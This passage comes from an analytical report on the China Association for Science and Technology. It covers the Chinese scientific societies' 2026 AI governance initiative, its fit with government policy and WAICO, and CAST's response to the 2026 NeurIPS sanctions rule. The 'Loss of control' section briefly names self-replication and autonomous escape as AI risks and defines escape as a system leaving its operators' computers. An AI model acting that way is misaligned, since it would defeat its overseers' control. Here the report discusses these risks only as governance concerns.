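CAST could act most easily on public understanding, because popularizing science is already a large part of its work. The public's role in the text is rather passive, though, since societies are to guide people to an accurate view of AI and nothing gives the public a part in setting the rules.

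### How close is it to the government's line?

The societies cite the government's position in their preamble and take much of their language from it. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) had already set the goal of "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", put ethics first, opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and supported discussions on a UN institution to govern AI. The societies repeat all of these points, and the English versions of both documents use the same words to require that AI "always remains under human control".

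Later official texts keep the same direction but add detail. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points. The tenth covers safety, including risk testing and emergency response, and the twelfth covers capacity-building through joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the official summary of a government-led meeting in Shanghai that July, goes further on safety. It says leading companies should equip large models with guardrails, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should have clear limits on what they may decide.

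| Text | Issued by | Severe risks | Capacity-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFEO principles, 2020 | International engineering federation | Harm to life and property; loss of control not mentioned | Help everyone to benefit from AI |
| Governance initiative, 2023 | Chinese government | Human control; misuse by terrorists | Assistance to developing countries |
| Action plan, 2025 | Shanghai conference | Controllability; emergency response | Laboratories, training, data |
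| Societies' initiative, April 2026 | 16 Chinese societies, with CAST organizing | Loss of control, self-replication, autonomous escape | Joint research and training |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Shanghai conference | Human control; frontier models; agents | Prominent place in global governance |

The scientists' own contribution is clearest where the initiative deals with research. The government had asked for AI technologies that people could review, monitor and trace, and the societies apply the same three verbs to academic publishing. They also add "academic barriers" to the government's list of complaints. The phrase closely fits the NeurIPS dispute, though the text names neither the conference nor any country. China's leaders make the same complaint about American policy, but in terms of trade and security. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping objected to "overstretching" national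 security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Associated Press).

The societies' initiative does not mention military uses of AI, although the government's 2023 text urges caution about them and Gong had wanted a weapons treaty. It also omits the phrase "human rights", which appears in WFEO's first principle. It mentions people's rights over their personal information, but the other rights in it belong mainly to countries. The international working group and the Chinese societies thus produced noticeably different ethics, even though CAST supported both.

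The government has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Others followed, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). By then there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve it (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

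WAICO differs slightly from what the societies had requested three months earlier. They wanted an institution within the UN framework, while *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry's account describes no role for CAST in it. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), which reports on a plan that the industry ministry helped to guide, does not mention CAST either. The government can therefore create AI ethics programmes abroad without CAST.

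### Loss of control

The societies' initiative is the only one of these CAST-linked texts to name severe risks from AI itself. Alongside present risks such as disinformation and privacy leaks, it lists potential systemic ones: loss of control, self-replication (an AI system copying itself) and autonomous escape (a system leaving the computers where its operators meant to keep it). The government's 2023 and 2025 texts include the general principle of control but not these specific scenarios. According to Xinhua, Xi said in his July speech that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. The speech came after the initiative, but nothing suggests that the initiative prompted it.

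As a remedy, the societies propose joint research and want to "explore" systems for assessing and monitoring risks and giving early warning. But the initiative does not specify which results should make a laboratory pause, whom the laboratory should tell, or who would check. Like WFEO's principles and the three official texts in the table, it has no deadlines or means of enforcement. It also does not mention AI agents, the systems most likely to act without supervision. Digital Watch links the text to risks from agents, but the specific concerns it reports, such as fraud and unclear responsibility for machine decisions, come from Cui Yong, a Tsinghua professor who commented on the release.

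Chinese scientists have spoken more sharply elsewhere. Within a week of the initiative, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Western and Chinese scientists jointly founded. The participants signed a statement warning that, on current trends, attackers with limited skills could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, 清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) describes the statement as a call for countries to act together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. On 30 April Xue Lan of Tsinghua joined American scholars in Washington for a public warning about existential risks, according to *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG,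 2026). The CAST-linked text is vague even though Chinese scientists have the concern and expertise to say more. A statement that 16 societies must all accept, and that has to fit official policy, will usually be milder than one that individuals sign.

### Should capacity-building come first?

There is a good case for putting capacity-building first. A country without trained staff, computing power or a competent regulator cannot test an AI system or enforce the safety rules it signs. It also has little influence over rules that others write. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, who spoke for the societies' initiative at its launch, pointed to widening gaps in capability between countries and the difficulty of reaching consensus on governance. For many governments, the immediate danger is missing the benefits of AI altogether. Governments can also agree on capacity-building, as they did when the UN General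 Assembly adopted a resolution on it by consensus.

Capacity-building puts no obligation on the relatively few companies, mostly American and Chinese, that build the most advanced models and create the gravest risks. Training engineers in Zambia does not make those companies test their models any better. Such training can also spread powerful tools faster than the means to control them. Because the societies defend each country's right to set policies according to its own conditions, a government could follow the initiative fully and require nothing of its developers. China gains either way, since the help brings foreign engineers into contact with Chinese models and institutions.

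CAST's defenders could make two fair arguments for capacity-building as one part of AI governance, but neither explains why safety duties should wait. The first is that capacity includes the ability to govern. China's 2025 action plan lists platforms for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments among its forms of aid, and countries that can run such assessments are better placed to demand safe products. The second is that CAST has no authority to regulate companies, so it would be odd to expect binding rules from it. The UN Secretary-General's February 2026 report on science in the age of AI recommends both capacity-building and safeguards based on ethical norms and accountability.

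CAST also has more power here than the reply suggests. Because its member societies must carry out its resolutions, it could ask their journals to require safety tests in papers on advanced models, or set a date for the ethics reviews that the initiative recommends. Neither step would need a treaty or a new international body.

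## What did the 2026 NeurIPS dispute show about CAST's power?

CAST usually seeks influence abroad by hosting, funding and nominating, but in March 2026 it put pressure on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual AI research meeting run by a foundation in California. The foundation had announced that it would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions. It apologized and narrowed the rule on the day CAST responded. But others had been protesting for longer, and the law had never required the part of the rule that the foundation dropped, so CAST may have been less powerful than the timing suggested.

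### Five days in March

The foundation published its handbook for authors on Monday 23 March. It wrote that US law barred it from providing services, including peer review and publishing, to people who represented sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces economic sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) called this the first explicit tie between NeurIPS submissions and sanctions compliance. Baptista reported for Reuters that an earlier, narrower rule had barred submissions from entities on one Treasury list.

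On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the national society for computing, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organizers promptly corrected the mistake, according to Guangming Daily (光明日报, 2026). The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members.

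Individuals also withdrew. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of the Chinese technology company Tencent declined senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers either, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

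CAST announced its measures on Friday 27 March, before the foundation apologized. Yicai Global (2026) reported them at 11:06 that morning, and Baptista places CAST's statement "earlier on Friday" and the apology "soon after". It was still Thursday evening in California, which may be why *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an online analysis for AI practitioners, dates CAST's action to 26 March. The same analysis mentions a vague first reply, without an apology, that NeurIPS posted on X on the 26th. If that is right, the foundation began reacting before CAST acted or at about the same time.

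### What did US law require?

The search tool covered several sanctions lists with different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list). The Treasury freezes the assets of those on it, and people and organizations under US jurisdiction generally may not deal with them. Another list only bars Americans from trading the publicly listed securities of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, so it does not restrict peer review.

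In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the tool covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars anyone on the SDN list and any person or institution that NeurIPS reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with a listed party. It allows submissions from those the government classes as "Non-SDN". The new text wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

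Press accounts conflict on which Chinese institutions were on which list. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article puts Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on the SDN list. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts Huawei and SMIC on the securities list. The second version is more likely for those two, because the corrected rule would still exclude them if they were on the SDN list, and the change would then hardly count as a reversal.

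It is less clear whether the first rule covered universities. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP report, names Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among institutions sanctioned by "various US government agencies", but doesn't specify the agency or list. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a Wired article, says the linked database included the Commerce Department's entity list, a separate trade blacklist. Other accounts describe only Treasury lists. If Wired is right, the first rule could have excluded a much wider group of researchers.

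The corrected rule may still be stricter than the law. No court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service to someone on the SDN list, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. In 2004 OFAC stopped requiring journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so engineering journals could keep reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. But that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, not people on the SDN list, and a foundation that misjudges the SDN rules takes a real legal risk.

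### What CAST did

The first paragraph of CAST's *Statement* (2026) ends scholars' applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. In the English version, money "previously allocated" for attendance will go to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights and are open, ethical and influential. The Chinese text, which CAST treats as authoritative, redirects applications and does not mention money already allocated. Reports that CAST "revoked" funding therefore probably overstate what it did.

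Applicants for research funding in China usually list a few of their best papers as representative works. In the second paragraph of its statement, CAST said it would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative works in applications for its own projects. But it would still recognize the academic influence of a Chinese scholar's NeurIPS paper if the relevant national society had evaluated it fairly by academic standards. This moves the judgement from the conference's reviewers to CAST's member societies, though CAST didn't explain in the statement how a society would evaluate a paper.

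These measures pressure researchers by changing what they gain from a paper. Those who need CAST's money to travel, or plan to apply for a CAST project, have a reason to send good work elsewhere. The announcement came more than five weeks before the early May deadline, so researchers had time to change their plans.

The direct effect is narrow, however, because the statement covers only CAST's own projects. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing CAST's recognition affects tenure reviews, grants and institutional rankings, but universities and other funders could still count the papers. They might also treat CAST's position as a political signal, which could matter more than the money. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior organizer of reviewing) said many Chinese colleagues would not submit because they feared their papers would seem "politically incorrect" and harm their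 careers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

Many headlines used the word "boycott", which fits the Federation's appeal better than CAST's statement. The Federation asked people to refuse to take part, while CAST withdrew its own support but did not forbid anyone to submit, review or attend. CAST came closer to calling for a boycott in a separate commentary, where it urged scholars and academic organizations to resist jointly.

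### Politics on both sides

*China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST's commentary accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" and trampling on long-standing rules of cooperation. Despite the rhetoric, CAST has a reasonable complaint. NeurIPS depends on authors and reviewers from many countries, but one country's sanctions law determines who may submit. The foundation's public board roster in 2025 listed no one from a mainland Chinese institution.

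Scientists elsewhere also objected. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, said the policy as originally worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive" if NeurIPS had enforced it. Yasser Roudi of King's College London thought the organizers should have disclosed whether they had asked OFAC for exemptions. Both were open to moving conferences out of the United States.

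NeurIPS replied that it had to obey the law and had never meant to go further. It said the corrected policy was consistent with its own past practice and with that of the computing and engineering societies ACM and IEEE. This answers the charge that it singled out Chinese companies on purpose. The wider objection to American jurisdiction remains, but the foundation cannot exempt itself from US law while it is a US organization.

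CAST's response also restricted exchange. A student with no link to a sanctioned company could lose travel money, and a good paper would count for less because of where it appeared. This was hard to reconcile with He Junke's assurance to the ISC in 2025 that CAST opposed any obstacles to exchange. CAST could reply that its money remained available for other international conferences and that temporary losses were justified to stop a discriminatory rule.

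That defence was much stronger before the apology than after it. The Federation had threatened to delist NeurIPS if the organizers did not correct their mistake, but CAST's statement did not say what NeurIPS would have to do for CAST to lift its measures. By mid-April CAST was still refusing to accept the papers, although its member societies had just published an initiative opposing "academic barriers".

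### Who changed the rule?

The order of events on 27 March is consistent with CAST having provided the final push, but does not prove that it did. The foundation has published no account of its deliberations beyond the apology, which thanks "the community" for raising the issue. It faced at least four pressures: the Federation's appeal, refusals by individual reviewers, CAST's measures, and its own discovery that its link went beyond the law.

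The Federation's appeal was probably the more immediate threat. NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the conference relied on more than 20,000 reviewers. A conference can accept a larger share of papers if submissions fall, but it cannot easily replace experienced reviewers a few weeks before a deadline. China's contribution to the conference was also growing. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, China overtook the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor.

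CAST raised the dispute from one discipline to the national level. When the Party-led umbrella body joined its computing society in protesting, NeurIPS had less reason to expect the protest to fade. CAST deserves some credit for that pressure, but the legal error made the foundation's decision much easier. The foundation could drop the wider restriction without breaking the law, and keeping it would have meant losing papers, reviewers and goodwill.

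NeurIPS's concession was also limited. Baptista reports that the correction restored the conference's earlier rule. Everyone on the SDN list remained barred, and Tang says the list includes about 873 Chinese entities. CAST did not get NeurIPS to drop any restriction that the foundation believed the law required.

A similar dispute in 2019 was settled more firmly. IEEE had stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, but it lifted the restriction after Chinese academics protested and the US Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not cover peer review. OFAC issued no such clarification in 2026, so the new wording depends on the foundation's own reading of sanctions law, which it could revise again.

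### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

Neither CAST nor the Federation appears to have publicly withdrawn its measures. CAST's statement names only the 2026 conference, so the funding ban would lapse unless CAST extends it to 2027. The Federation seems not to have carried out its threat to delist NeurIPS. In June, a staff page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, still listed NeurIPS in the top rank of the Federation's recommended conferences. The page is not the Federation's own and could be out of date, but the foundation's correction had removed the stated reason for delisting.

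No count of Chinese submissions or acceptances has emerged for NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. NeurIPS (2026) announced in August that workshop proposals had risen significantly, to 477, but did not break that total down by country. Some prominent mainland scientists are taking part. Wang Yisen of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and Liu Tieyan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is to give an invited talk on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first invited speaker in the main programme from a mainland university or research institute. Senior scientists depend much less on CAST's travel money than doctoral students do.

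The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offers a limited comparison. The Federation had downgraded it from A to B, and Chinese universities use these ranks in promotion and performance reviews. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60% of all submissions, and the organizers accepted 541 of them, or about 13.3%. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, concludes that the Federation's ranks may influence authors less than people assume.

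That conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't fully support it. The report gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so submissions might have been even higher without the downgrade. A B rank also leaves a paper with some official value and carries no accusation of disloyalty, whereas the NeurIPS dispute involved an open appeal to refuse and a public condemnation by CAST. Still, the IJCAI figures make a mass withdrawal from NeurIPS less likely, since many Chinese authors clearly value a well-known conference even when their own professional society downgrades it.

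CAST may have a longer-term aim than reducing submissions for one year. In April, a scientist who helps run a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies had approached organizers about making domestic meetings more competitive. CAST has more control over those meetings than over NeurIPS's rules because it can direct its own funding and its member societies run many of China's conferences. It will still have to persuade researchers to send their best work to them, and Chinese authors' interest in IJCAI suggests that official rankings alone won't be enough.
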